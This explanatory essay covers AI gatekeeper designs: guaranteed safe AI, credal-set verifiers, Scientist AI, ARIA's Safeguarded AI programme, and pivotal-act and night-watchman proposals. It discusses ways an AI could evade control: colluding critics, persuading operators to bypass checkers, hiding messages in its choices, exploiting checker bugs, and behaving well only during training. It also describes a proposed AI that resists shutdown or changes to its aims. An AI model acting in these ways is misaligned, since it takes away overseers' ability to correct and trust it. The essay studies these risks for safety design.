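Drexler expects separate roles to make imperfect alignment methods more effective, without requiring proofs. This depends on how independent the critics are. Suppose three critics each miss 10 per cent of dangerous plans. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.1 per cent, but if the critics are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they still miss 10 per cent.

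Critics might also collude with the planner. Drexler's arguments convinced Dalrymple that people can make collusion very unlikely, though he thought this would take careful design and a large number of systems. He thought two superintelligent AIs in an unconstrained debate would almost certainly collude. A mathematical proof is attractive partly because it stays valid even if every AI that helped find it was colluding.

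### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a whole family of designs of this kind. The paper's 17 authors include Bengio and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In their definition, a guaranteed safe system has four parts:

- a policy π, which gives the probability of each action, based on everything the AI has observed and done so far;
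- a world model m, which gives one or more probability distributions over what happens next, for each state and action;
- a safety specification ψ, which assigns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to each policy and world model;
- a verifier, which calculates that number or puts limits on it.

The system qualifies if the verifier shows that the number is in an acceptable range. For the grid, ψ(π, m) could be the highest probability, according to m, that a blackout kills someone, and the acceptable range could be anything below 0.01.

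Dalrymple and colleagues require the specification to have a ceiling, as the features in the deontic sufficiency hypothesis do, so that an AI gains nothing by going beyond it.

They also grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives the lowest grade, one from the middle and the highest.

| Component | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with all assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
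| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a limited purpose | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no numerical guarantee | 6: testing that would cover every possible input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier of at least grade 8, which can measure how much it has left uncovered after a finite time. Grade 9 adds a guaranteed upper limit on the probability of failure, given the world model. Ordinary safety testing is near the bottom of the scale because testers who find no dangerous behaviour may have missed it.

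The highest grade of specification amounts to a complete statement of human values, which people following this approach hope to do without. But a design can combine a high grade on one scale with a modest grade on another. One proposed example is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Its specification covers a tiny part of what people care about, yet the synthesiser could remove one route to an existential catastrophe.

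Approving a plan for a limited time makes verification easier, because less can happen in a week than in a decade. When the approval expires, the system must get a new one or move to a safe state. Switching off isn't always safe. It would be dangerous to cut the power to a self-driving car's controller on a motorway or to abandon an electricity grid in winter, so the system also needs a trustworthy backup.

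### Trusting the checker instead of the searcher

It may take a superintelligence to find a policy and a proof that the policy is safe, but people can check the proof without trusting the AI. Similarly, if a stranger tells you that 8,633 is 89 × 97, you can check by multiplying, whether or not he is honest, even though finding the factors is harder. Checking a proof means checking that each step follows from earlier ones, which Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines of human-written code can do. People have to understand that code and the statement it checks, but not the AI, its policy or the proof.

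Untrusted AI can help a checker work faster. Suppose the checker has to prove that a policy never overloads a cable at any temperature between −20 and 40 degrees. It calculates a cautious upper bound on the load for the whole range. If that bound is too high to prove the cable safe, it splits the range in two and tries each half, and keeps splitting until every piece is either safe or clearly unsafe. An AI can suggest where to split. A malicious suggestion can waste hours, but it can't make the checker accept a temperature range for which it hasn't bounded the load.

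Dalrymple wants people to understand the world model, but they would not need to understand the policy. In chess, for example, the rules fit on a page, but nobody can write down everything a strong program does. A proof about the policy would cover the whole neural network, including the parts no human could interpret.

A safety proof can't show that its own premises, the world model and the specification, are correct, so the AI systems that help write them need much more supervision than the AI that searches for a policy. Even without malice, a capable searcher may also exploit gaps in the world model, just as it may exploit gaps in a list of rules.

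The searcher must have no other way of influencing people. An AI that can chat with the grid's engineers could persuade them to bypass the checker. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI for finding proofs could interact only with a theorem-proving program, and learn from mathematics and computer science but almost nothing else. That seems workable, but it is harder for an AI that has to plan for hospitals and power stations, because the world model would teach it a great deal about people.

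### Refusing a plan on the worst estimate

Often nobody knows which world model is right. A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions, for use when no single one can be trusted. Suppose the AI proposes shutting down an old power station before a cold spell, and the gatekeeper's limit on the chance of a deadly blackout is 1 per cent. Engineers have three defensible models of how demand rises in extreme cold:

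| Model | Chance of a deadly blackout |
|---|---|
| Demand rises slowly | 0.1 per cent |
| Demand rises steadily | 0.3 per cent |
| Demand surges | 2 per cent |

The average is 0.8 per cent, which is below the limit. But the gatekeeper uses the highest figure in the set, 2 per cent, so it rejects the plan. Dalrymple's sets also include every weighted mixture of their members, but these don't raise the highest figure, because a mixture's probability is a weighted average of the three figures.

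Averaging would require choosing weights. The plan passes with equal weights, but giving the surge model half the weight raises the average to 1.1 per cent, and the plan fails. If nobody can justify one set of weights over the other, the decision is arbitrary. With a credal set, the plan has to be acceptable whichever model is right.

A refusal needn't be final. The AI could submit a new plan that leaves the power station on standby and keeps the risk below 1 per cent even if demand surges. Or engineers could study past cold spells and find good evidence against the surge model, which would bring the highest risk estimate down to 0.3 per cent. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that a gatekeeper with a range of estimates can defer a plan as well as approve or block it. A plan that is safe under some models but too risky under others is a natural one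 to refer to people.

The same method can handle human behaviour, which no readable model will predict accurately. The world model can list several things an operator might do, such as following an instruction, ignoring it or misreading it, without assigning probabilities. The verifier then has to show that the plan is safe in each of these cases.

One drawback is that a single far-fetched model can block every plan. If one model in the set gives every plan a 5 per cent chance of disaster, the gatekeeper will never approve anything, and somebody has to decide whether to keep that model. The limit also applies to each plan separately, so the total risk still grows with the number of plans, as it does with the number of choices a quantiliser makes.

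Dalrymple wanted to build the world model with *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that extends the idea of a credal set. Kolly and Segerie report that Vanessa Kosoy, one of its developers, claimed only three people in the world fully understood the main texts on it. This is a problem for a plan that requires people to understand the model, although nobody needs the full theory to follow the power station example.

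### Two strawberries on a plate

A well-known test problem in AI safety asks an AI to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to the level of cells, though not molecules, with no other large effect on the world. The task sounds trivial, but copying a strawberry cell by cell would take biotechnology that nobody has, and an AI able to invent it could probably also invent a plague. A commenter on Dalrymple's 2022 proposal used the problem to explain what his theorem would have to say. In symbols, it would be roughly this:

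For every world model m in the credal set M, P_m(S and N | π) ≥ 1 − δ.

S means that the two strawberries are on the plate, N means that nothing else of importance has changed, and δ is a small allowance for failure. A policy that does nothing satisfies only N, while one that makes the strawberries and kills everyone who might interfere satisfies only S.

S can be stated only in a world model that connects quantum chemistry with cells, and cells with strawberries and plates. N is harder to state. It could require that people, companies and ecosystems be about as they would have been if the AI had never run, but "about" has to allow for buying laboratory supplies and rule out a small amount of poison in every river. N also needs a date for this comparison, and a policy could satisfy N and still release something whose effects appear only after that date.

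Choosing M is harder still. It has to be wide enough that at least one model in the set reveals any harm a hostile AI tries to hide, so that the proof fails, but narrow enough for some useful policy to pass. If M includes a model in which all the air in the laboratory rushes into one corner, no policy can guarantee the strawberries. The commenter thought that much of the real work was hidden in striking this balance, and that if it was possible, somebody should be able to demonstrate it in a toy example. Dalrymple reportedly agreed.

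Kolly and Segerie proposed such a demonstration in 2023, a version of Super Mario with credal sets. One of them later wrote that nobody had built it after two years, and that this lack of prototypes was the main obstacle to recommending such designs to policymakers. By then Dalrymple was running a programme at ARIA based on similar ideas. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the programme now builds open-source tools for producing formally verified software and other artefacts.

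### Scientist AI

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a very different gatekeeper called Scientist AI, a predictor with no goals of its own. They hope scientists will use it for research, including on how to build safer superintelligence, and that developers will use it as a guardrail for other AIs. When an AI agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the chance of harm, and the system blocks the action if that chance is too high.

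This avoids two of the hardest parts of the Open Agency Architecture. Nobody has to write a formal model of the world, and people can describe the harm in ordinary language. But the trusted component is now a huge neural network instead of a few hundred lines of code. If it had goals of its own, it could approve plans that served them. The case for Scientist AI therefore depends on showing that training won't produce such goals.

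*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes, as a first safeguard, that developers relabel the training text before training Scientist AI. Language models learn to continue human text, so they may pick up human drives along with human knowledge. After relabelling, "The bridge is safe" becomes "on 3 May the bridge's owner stated that the bridge is safe". The predictor then has to estimate whether the bridge is safe, which is one possible explanation for the owner's statement. Another is that the owner wants to avoid paying for repairs. In this way, the predictor can learn about human lying and ambition without learning to lie or to be ambitious.

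The other safeguard concerns rewards. A forecast that a bank will fail can start a panic that makes it fail. If developers rewarded a predictor whenever its published forecasts came true, training could favour forecasts that caused their own success. Bengio and colleagues instead want training to be *consequence-invariant*, which means that it never favours a predictor because of what happens after people see its answers. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its target is the Bayesian posterior,

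Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ),

where P₀ is a set of initial probabilities and Dₙ is the data. The target is therefore fixed before the predictor answers any questions. If a forecast does cause a panic, developers can include the panic in the data for a later model, but they can't use it to reward the current one or to choose between versions of it. That last rule could be hard to keep, since companies normally prefer the version that their customers like best.

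The predictor can still answer questions about its own influence, and the guardrail needs it to. Let H be a harm that the designers have specified. The predictor estimates the probability of H if the system releases an answer, p₁, and if it withholds the answer, p₀. The system withholds the answer if

ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. With α = 0.5, an answer that raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent scores 0.69, so the system withholds it. An answer that raises the risk from 10 to 11 per cent scores only 0.11 and goes through, although it adds ten times as much risk. The rule therefore becomes more permissive, in absolute terms, as the world becomes more dangerous. It also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. During the acute risk period, doing nothing may be one of the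 more dangerous options.

### How unlikely is a dangerous predictor?

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues proved a limit on the probability of this:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

All possible predictors are sorted into bands by how far each is from the Bayesian target, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

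They use a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate why R might be tiny. Suppose the chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each, or 10,000 in total. If each mistake occurs in 1 per cent of predictors, independently of the others, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The figure depends almost entirely on the mistakes being independent, though the theorem doesn't assume this and Bengio and colleagues present the figure only as an illustration. A single false belief, such as "flattery never hurts anyone", or a single hidden goal could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If one predictor in a million had such a fault, R would be at least one in a million, however many messages the harm required. They answer that any such fault would still have to produce a very particular pattern of errors, and that most of the ways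 a predictor can be inaccurate don't fit the pattern. That is plausible, but nobody can calculate R or C. Finding many dangerous predictors would show that R is large, but finding none would not show that it is small.

### Honest, but about what?

A predictor's network might contain knowledge that its answers don't reflect. Researchers call the problem of extracting this knowledge *eliciting latent knowledge*. Scientist AI partly addresses it by writing out intermediate statements and assigning a probability to each, so that a reader can see why it rates a plan as safe. Training penalises probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network could still contain knowledge that these statements don't express.

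An honest predictor can also be wrong. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary from the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, says that the safety case doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger systems that use the predictor to act. Honest mistakes are a serious problem for a guardrail, because the agent it checks may be searching for them. If the predictor wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 10,000, an agent that submits 50,000 different dangerous plans has a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The system would have to limit attempts or shut the agent down after repeated refusals.

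Somebody also has to choose H, the definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think H can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and is never a training goal. Keeping H out of training helps prevent the predictor from learning to exploit flaws in H, but it doesn't help against an agent that searches for harms the designers left out. Scientist AI therefore also needs something like the deontic sufficiency hypothesis.

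*AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection alongside independent verification and operational controls. If an agent proposes installing a software patch, for example, Scientist AI could estimate the likely harms, a verifier could prove that the patch leaves certain functions unchanged, and the operators could install it on a few machines first.

### What has LawZero built?

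LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. Its immediate aim is to build a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. An entirely new model might come later.

The 2026 safety paper lists requirements for relabelling the training data but gives no finished method for doing it, and it leaves the experimental tests to future work. In late July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating Scientist AI's core components at scale.

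By late November, LawZero's research page listed papers and experiments but no guardrail for others to use. In one experiment, researchers gave open language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters a text and disturbed their internal activity at one sentence. The models could identify the sentence. Some could also learn to tell random noise from *dropout*, a disturbance that developers have used in training. The researchers discuss whether a model might use such signals to work out that it is being trained. A model that could do this might behave well only during training, one of the dangers that Scientist AI is supposed to remove.

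## Can such guarantees be had in the real world?

To guarantee that an AI won't black out a hospital, somebody has to find a proof, the statement it proves has to cover the blackouts people care about, and the grid has to behave as the world model predicts. Finding proofs has become much easier since Dalrymple published his plan in 2022, but writing the right statement and building an accurate world model are still hard.

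### Finding proofs

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean community certified it as correct in its blog post *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Dozens of people compiled the proof's 17 million lines of code, and several independently written programs checked the proof, without anyone having to read it first. According to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, one of these programs finished in less than 28 minutes. A gatekeeper could check an untrusted AI's proof the same way, so the length of a proof is no longer much of an obstacle.

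The checkers themselves can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding them during 2026. He responded by building a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof. He had not seen an AI exploit such a bug unless asked to, but an AI trying to get a dangerous plan past a gatekeeper would have a reason to exploit one.

Proofs about neural networks are harder to find than this success suggests. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, largely agrees, but her reply, *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that nobody needs to verify the large model. Steve Omohundro,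 another co-author, explains in a comment there that the AI can compute a solution in any way, as long as it supplies a proof with it. For example, the AI could propose tomorrow's schedule for the power stations and prove that the schedule is safe, which is much easier than proving that a neural network will make safe decisions all winter.

Some jobs do need a network that reacts within seconds. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's latest plan for the ARIA programme of the same name, accepts that an ordinary proof that such a network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. The programme aims to use *neural certificates* instead, which are compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easier to check. One kind gives each state of the grid a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If every possible step lowers the number, the grid has to settle down. An AI can search for a suitable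 way to assign the numbers, and the checker only has to confirm that the number falls at every possible step.

Some limits will also remain however much AI improves. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that any fixed, sound verifier can't certify cases above some level of complexity, even when they comply with the rules. A case's complexity is roughly the length of the shortest program that would produce it. A gatekeeper will therefore refuse some safe plans, which is inconvenient but rarely dangerous, and designers can ask the AI for simpler ones.

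### Stating what to prove

A perfectly valid proof can prove the wrong thing. The mathematics blog Xena gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but suppose someone writes it in Lean like this:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

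In mathematics, trying to prove a statement often exposes this kind of mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. The Xena blog describes a recent machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. By far the best evidence that the statement is right is that an AI proved it.

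A safety specification lacks this protection. If engineers forget to include dialysis clinics in the rule about hospitals losing power, the rule becomes easier to satisfy and the proof easier to find. A proof found quickly may therefore indicate that the specification is incomplete.

People can also misunderstand what a proof covers. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who heard that a paper "came with a Lean proof" could easily assume that the main theorem had been proved in Lean. A minister who heard that an AI system came with a safety proof could similarly misunderstand what had been proved.

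The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case because its statement was already in Lean's standard mathematical library, where experts had vetted it. Two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Nobody has a comparable statement of existential safety to check a proof against.

Ammann's answer is to specify less, so that engineers list only the states that one system must not enter, such as a cable carrying more than its rated load. They can also publish the specification for others to criticise, which is harder with rules that developers instil by training. This is a good answer for cables, but Ammann also wants these methods to handle AIs that may be able to exploit human psychology, and a commenter asked how anyone would write a specification that prevents this.

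Part of Ammann's answer is to stop the AI from communicating. Suppose 1,024 schedules for the power stations all meet the specification. An AI that can choose any of them can hide a 10-bit message in its choice, perhaps for another AI to read. Ammann would require a proof that no other solution meets the specification. The AI could then send at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer. For a grid, the specification would need a tie-breaking rule that leaves exactly one acceptable schedule. Proving that no other schedule qualifies could be much harder than proving that a given schedule is safe. Ammann would also accept a looser limit on how much information the choice can carry.

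### When the world model is wrong

Suppose a gatekeeper certifies that a plan has at most a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, according to its world model. Suppose too that there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something important, and that the plan would then have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. Nearly all of it comes from the possible omission. A better proof that cut the certified risk to one in a billion would leave the total at about one in a thousand. To bring the total down to two in a million, engineers would have to reduce the chance of an omission from 1 per cent to one in 100,000, and a safety proof can't show that they have.

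This is the main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024). Its example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software would not fail from internal bugs. But about half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 to 40 per cent.

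Dickson thinks the most worrying threats from AI are also among the hardest to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he argues, you would have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an especially simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. You would also need data on the body's initial state. Mapping about a millionth of one human brain took Google's scientists years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

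Ammann replies that a model can be incomplete and still be safe to rely on, as long as it is *sound*, meaning that every statement in it is true. If a model's only prediction is that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees, the model is sound whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 45. For the virus, she would check whether any of its proteins could interact with a protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. If none could, the virus can't infect people, so there is no need to predict how often a patient would cough.

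This is a much more manageable calculation, though Ammann says the wider system she has in mind is still too hard for current technology. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it covers only one way DNA can do harm. A virus that destroyed the world's wheat would pass, and so would DNA that somebody planned to insert directly into human cells. Omohundro suggests a simpler method, where a safety board lists the permitted DNA sequences and the synthesiser provably makes nothing else. That seems workable for a synthesiser, because biologists make the difficult judgement before anyone writes a proof. But a list of all permitted actions for an AI that runs a country's economy would be far too long to be practical.

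Dickson also points out that a proof covers a design, but the particular machine a customer has to trust might have a faulty transistor or a secret back door. Ammann would link the proof to the system with cryptography and use special hardware to detect tampering. This would reduce the problem, but people would then have to trust the factory that made the hardware.

### Can AI build the model?

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs much more than with models, and so far he looks right. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues asked five language models to turn written descriptions of nine simple games into formal world models. Of the 135 results, 134 ran without mechanical errors, but only 28 exactly matched the researchers' own models.

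On average, the worst language model reproduced 31 per cent of the structure in the researchers' versions, and the best reproduced 56 per cent. The language models' main error was adding structure that didn't belong. Some additions would only make a gatekeeper too cautious, but a missing event could hide a danger. The scoring is harsh, because two sensible people can divide the same game into different states. The researchers had also switched off the language models' extended reasoning. Even so, these were small games with known rules. In another part of the study, using stories about social situations, just naming the country changed the structure most of the language models produced.

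Ammann would keep human experts in charge of the world model, because a misaligned AI working alone could leave something out on purpose. But the experts can't rely on accurate predictions alone to show that a world model is safe to use, as Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works. For example, a model of electricity demand could be right every day for ten years and still be wrong about the first severe ice storm.

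### Monitors and backups

Engineers can also plan for the model to be wrong. A *run-time monitor* compares what happens with what the model predicted. If demand on the grid rises faster than any model in the gatekeeper's set allows, the monitor switches control to a simpler, more cautious system. In the example above, a monitor that caught nine out of ten omissions in time would cut the total risk from about one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000, a much bigger improvement than any better proof could offer.

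The backup also makes verification easier. In a design Ammann describes, the gatekeeper only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the old controller could still take over and bring the grid back to normal. It doesn't have to prove that an advanced AI will keep the grid safe indefinitely. As soon as the gatekeeper can't show that the old controller could recover the grid, the old controller takes over. The AI can therefore do things that nobody knows how to verify over a whole winter, provided that such a recovery always remains possible.

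Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. He is right that "guaranteed" is a misleading word for a result that depends on an uncertain model. But it is still sensible to have both such a result and monitoring, just as people inspect bridges even when they trust the engineer's calculations.

But monitors and backups work best when mistakes are quickly visible and reversible. A grid operator can restart a power station, but switching to a backup wouldn't undo the worldwide spread of a lethal virus. A monitor may also detect nothing unusual while people gradually hand their decisions over to AI. The gatekeeper uses its world model to determine whether the backup could still recover, so one omission from that model could make both the proof and the backup fail.

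### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK has spent more than two years trying to find out how much these methods can do. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a programme to build a gatekeeper and show that it worked in at least one narrow area, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full use would be worth billions of pounds. ARIA backed the programme with £59 million. Each of its three strands was meant to address a common doubt.

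| Strand | Doubt it was meant to answer | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for writing models, specifications and proofs | Nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world | Expanded, with an extra £18 million |
| Machine learning | An AI that provably met a specification couldn't compete with other AI | Cancelled in November 2025 |
| Applications | Nobody would use such an AI | Call for projects on physical systems dropped, with cybersecurity now first |

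Dalrymple explained the first cancellation in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The machine-learning strand would have paid a team to train AI systems to use the programme's tools. But every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the abilities the team was supposed to create. He already thought ARIA would probably reject every applicant. When a colleague asked why they didn't stop, he quickly agreed. The £18 million set aside for the strand went to the tools instead.

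The applications strand changed a few months later. The programme had planned to have AI control real physical systems, partly to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than giving everyone access to a general chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, rapid progress had by then disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA wanted results sooner and in an area under more immediate threat. The programme's leaders had also lost confidence in an international agreement to use gatekeepers. Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and her May 2026 plan made cybersecurity the first application. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

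ARIA cancelled the main test of a gatekeeper for physical systems before anyone could run it, so the programme has neither shown that such a gatekeeper is impossible nor answered its critics. Better AI was a good reason to stop funding specialised training, but it doesn't show that anyone can write a sound model of a national grid, let alone of the world. According to Ammann's plan, people's trust will increasingly have to rest on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs.

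Results from the original applications are still modest. One team, SAILS, studied supply chains for medicines. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of the supply chains, and identified promising uses for AI. By mid-2026 it was working with companies to build and test systems. This is useful preparation, but still far from an AI that runs a supply chain with a proven limit on the risk.

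### What verified software can do

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because formal verification already works there. Researchers have proved the correctness of seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can do. The US defence research agency DARPA used seL4 and other verified components in its HACMS programme. Professional attackers spent a long time trying to break into the resulting systems, including a helicopter, but failed to compromise the verified components.

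Software suits proof because the world that the proof has to model is mostly a computer, which engineers designed to follow exact rules. The specification can also be exact, such as a requirement that one program never reads another's memory. Some model error remains, since chips can overheat or contain design flaws, but far less than in a model of an economy.

The main drawback is that the work needed for a proof has historically grown much too fast as programs get larger, so engineers have verified small components rather than whole systems. If AI can write a 17-million-line proof in number theory, proofs about much larger programs may soon be practical, although large programs also need longer specifications. Dalrymple's leading idea in late 2025 was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In 2026, ARIA invited some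 teams to build and verify security-critical components, and others to attack them.

Verified software could close off some routes to an existential catastrophe by making it much harder for an AI to break out of the computer it runs on, or for a government to steal a powerful model and remove its safeguards. Hatfield-Dodds would welcome better software security, but says it can be part of an AI safety plan and isn't really a plan itself. A commenter replied that a safe and powerful AI would be of little use if a hostile state could steal a copy, which seems a strong reason to include security in the plan. But a secure computer will still carry out a harmful order from someone with the right password, who may have been persuaded to give it.

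Ammann thinks guaranteed safe AI suits areas that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, such as power grids and supply chains. It is a poor fit for chatbots, or for anything that depends on what particular people decide to do. She also limits it to AIs that can't discover and exploit new physics on their own. Two of Dalrymple's five routes to catastrophe, the economic squeeze and superpersuasion, work almost entirely through people's decisions, so these methods currently offer little protection against them.

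She hopes that many narrow guarantees could together protect a large part of society. They might, but a guarantee for one system can depend on what happens in another. Dalrymple's original plan noted that a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity, so the grid's guarantee could fail because of a decision in the health system, even if that decision had passed its own safety check. Somebody would have to model how the systems affect each other, and most of those effects depend on how people behave.

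## Who would agree to such a system, and who would control it?

An AI that only prevents catastrophes still needs power over people, because people would cause many of those catastrophes. If a laboratory is about to train a dangerous AI or release a dangerous virus, the system has to find out and stop it, whatever the laboratory's owners and government want. Even if the list of harms it should prevent is short, somebody has to write it and decide who may change it. Countries with nuclear weapons also have to let an AI police them.

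### The AI nanny

An early version of the idea is the *AI nanny*, which would look after humanity until humanity could look after itself. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes an AI about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would be connected to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots. It would stop people from developing technologies that threatened its work, and would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel chose only for convenience. In the meantime, people would work out what kind of future they wanted.

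Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technological progress, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and that people are becoming less able to keep watch. He also thought a nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could bring about a good long-run future. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagreed and, according to the wiki entry *nanny ai*, suggested that making a nanny safe would mean solving most, if not all, of the same problems. That seems right about Goertzel's design, whose goals also included abolishing disease, involuntary death and scarcity, but less clearly so about an AI with only a few things to prevent.

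The nanny would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. This consent rule would not protect minorities. For example, most of the world might not mind if the nanny closed every biology laboratory in one small country.

When critics said an AI nanny would require a world government, Goertzel agreed that it would, "sort of". Either one party would install the nanny without asking everyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now. He expected cooperation to become much easier once leaders understood the risks.

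### Pivotal acts

A *pivotal act* is one action that ends the acute risk period. Yudkowsky's usual example is having an AI burn all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He argued in *AGI Ruin* that no mild pivotal act exists, because an AI that could stop every other developer from destroying the world a year later would be too powerful to be safe through weakness alone.

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch examines an argument for such acts that he had heard from dozens of people:

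1. Advanced AI could cause human extinction unless developers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe one lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an AI that kills everyone.
3. Therefore, the first group should use its AI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

Critch accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion. His only change to the premises is that he would say "the world" lets the projects continue. He argues that long before a company has an AI that can destroy its competitors' hardware, it will have other AIs that surprise people. It can show these to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

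He also thinks the plan does harm even if nobody carries it out. The company has to hire people willing to attack its competitors, and such people will find it hard to work with other institutions or, eventually, with each other. Employees change jobs, so competitors will hear about the plan and have reason to fear for their own safety and to hurry to build a powerful AI first.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to stop dangerous AI by force in an emergency, such as disabling hardware with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but that AI developers shouldn't be the ones planning to do it. One commenter replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. People who favour pivotal acts mostly do so because they don't expect governments or the United Nations to act in time, and the disagreement largely depends on whether better evidence would get those institutions to do so.

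In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch next proposed dividing the job among many institutions. In his example, states and companies each build parts of an "AI immune system" that makes the internet much more secure and includes devices that can shut down any computer that appears to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied by asking who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are.

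Yudkowsky is right that a country that refuses faces the same coercion whether one company or fifty governments impose it. But dividing the job makes rivals less likely to panic while the system is being built, and gives more people a chance to catch a mistake. Another commenter asked what a system in the United States would do if it detected a rogue AI in China or Russia. If the alarm was false, shutting down the computer would be an unprovoked attack on a nuclear power.

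### What a night watchman would do

A night-watchman AI is meant to provide similar protection by agreement. Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, developed his version during a week at Forethought in 2025. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, he imagines that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence and expect to have it within a year or two, and that researchers have more or less solved alignment. The two countries then make the night watchman the centrepiece of a treaty. It would:

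- prevent invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism, but leave ordinary crimes to national governments;
- stop anyone from building a comparably powerful AI that might interfere with its work;
- resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through a procedure that its founders agreed in advance;
- stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early;
- prevent other kinds of lock-in, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent;
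- prevent extortion and other underhanded tactics in negotiations between countries.

If Russia were preparing to invade Poland, the night watchman would warn Russia that the invasion would fail. Neyman thinks Russia would then back down. If it didn't, the night watchman would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone. This works only if the night watchman is stronger than any army, though the founding powers might have to lend it forces at first.

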